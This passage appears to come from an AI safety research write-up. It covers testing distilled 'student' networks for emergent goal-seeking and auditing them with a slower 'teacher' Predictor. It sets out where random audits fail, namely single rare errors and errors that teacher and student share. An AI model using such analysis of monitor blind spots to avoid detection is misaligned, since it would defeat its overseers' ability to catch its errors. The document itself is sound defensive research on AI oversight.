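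If none of the 50 students in a group steers, the true rate of steering could still be up to about 6%. Small networks may also be unable to develop goals that a large Predictor could. Developers would therefore learn more from finding a goal in students with new random weights than from finding none, because a goal would show that a goal-free teacher and new random weights are not enough to prevent goals.

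### Keeping the teacher as an auditor

After release, developers could keep the slow teacher and have it recheck some of the student's answers. In the earlier example, an averaged answer took 300 calls to the Predictor. If a one-pass student uses about as much compute as one call, rechecking 1% of its answers adds three calls per answer on average. The system then uses four times as much compute as the student alone, but only about a seventy-fifth as much as using the teacher for every answer.

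Random audits are good at detecting repeated errors. In the chatbot example, serious harm required 10,000 wrong approvals. A 1% audit has less than a 1% chance of missing all of the first 500, so operators would probably notice the problem long before the 10,000th. The audit offers little protection against a single disastrous approval, because it would miss it 99% of the time. In the earlier guardrail example, which had 70 severe errors a day, the audit would find fewer than one a day on average.

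Developers can reduce the risk by sending some questions to the teacher before anyone acts on the student's answer. These could include requests involving dangerous materials, unfamiliar requests, and cases where the conformal set extends past the guardrail's limit. Random checks are still necessary because a student that is confidently wrong may give no sign that its answer needs checking. Audits have to compare probabilities rather than verdicts, because a drift from 4% to 0.1% would go unnoticed if both passed a 5% limit.

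Developers can also use an audit to reject a student without violating consequence-invariance, as long as the student's earlier answers did not influence which questions the audit contains.

The audit cannot detect errors that teacher and student share, such as those caused by the loss of theory B. Shared errors are likely in the 2026 design, because the slow answer would come from many calls to the same Predictor that taught the student. A second, separately trained teacher could catch some of them, though independent samplers can miss the same theories. Simulated worlds in which theory B is true would expose the error in both networks, but somebody would have to think of theory B to build them.
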